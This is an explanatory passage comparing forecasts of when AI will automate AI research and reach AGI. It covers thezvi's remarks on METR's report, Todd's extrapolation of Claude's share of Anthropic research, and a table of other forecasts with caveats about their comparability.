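According to thezvi, METR's report led many people to expect automated AI research sooner, though he had already expected something like it. He describes a twofold speed-up as several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid self-improvement. He says full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away by a "naive extrapolation", but that this could be wrong because of, for example, mistaken estimates or unnoticed bottlenecks.

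In a comment that thezvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures. He projects that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that AI could be close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

Claude's share rose from about 1% in February to 26% in August. When it would reach 90% depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If growth follows a straight line, it will get there around the end of November 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, in which the odds grow by the same factor every month, it will get there around the beginning of February 2027. Both curves fit the two figures perfectly, but neither allows for the last tasks being much harder than the first. Even at 90%, humans would still supervise the research.

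Other forecasts concern different events, so their dates don't measure the same thing.

| Forecast | What would have to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research; later, AI does nearly all of it | Mid-2027; end of 2027 |
| OpenAI (a target) | An AI researcher that can advance AI and its safety | March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues (tentative extrapolations) | AI can do research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 |
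| Kwa, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

OpenAI's date is a goal set by a company that wants to attract staff and investors, so it deserves less weight as a prediction. Kwa's date comes from a simple model with eight adjustable numbers. He published the model before METR had examined Anthropic's data.

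The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"), surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that did all of Anthropic's research but was only an average divorce lawyer would not qualify. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

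If AI took over AI research in 2027 and this set off the explosion that Good described, it would be strange for the resulting systems to need another 23 years to practice divorce law well. A forecaster can consistently expect automated AI research early and AGI late only by expecting a weak feedback loop, either because the loop will soon slow down or because the remaining occupations depend on things that faster AI research can't supply, such as years of experience with clients.
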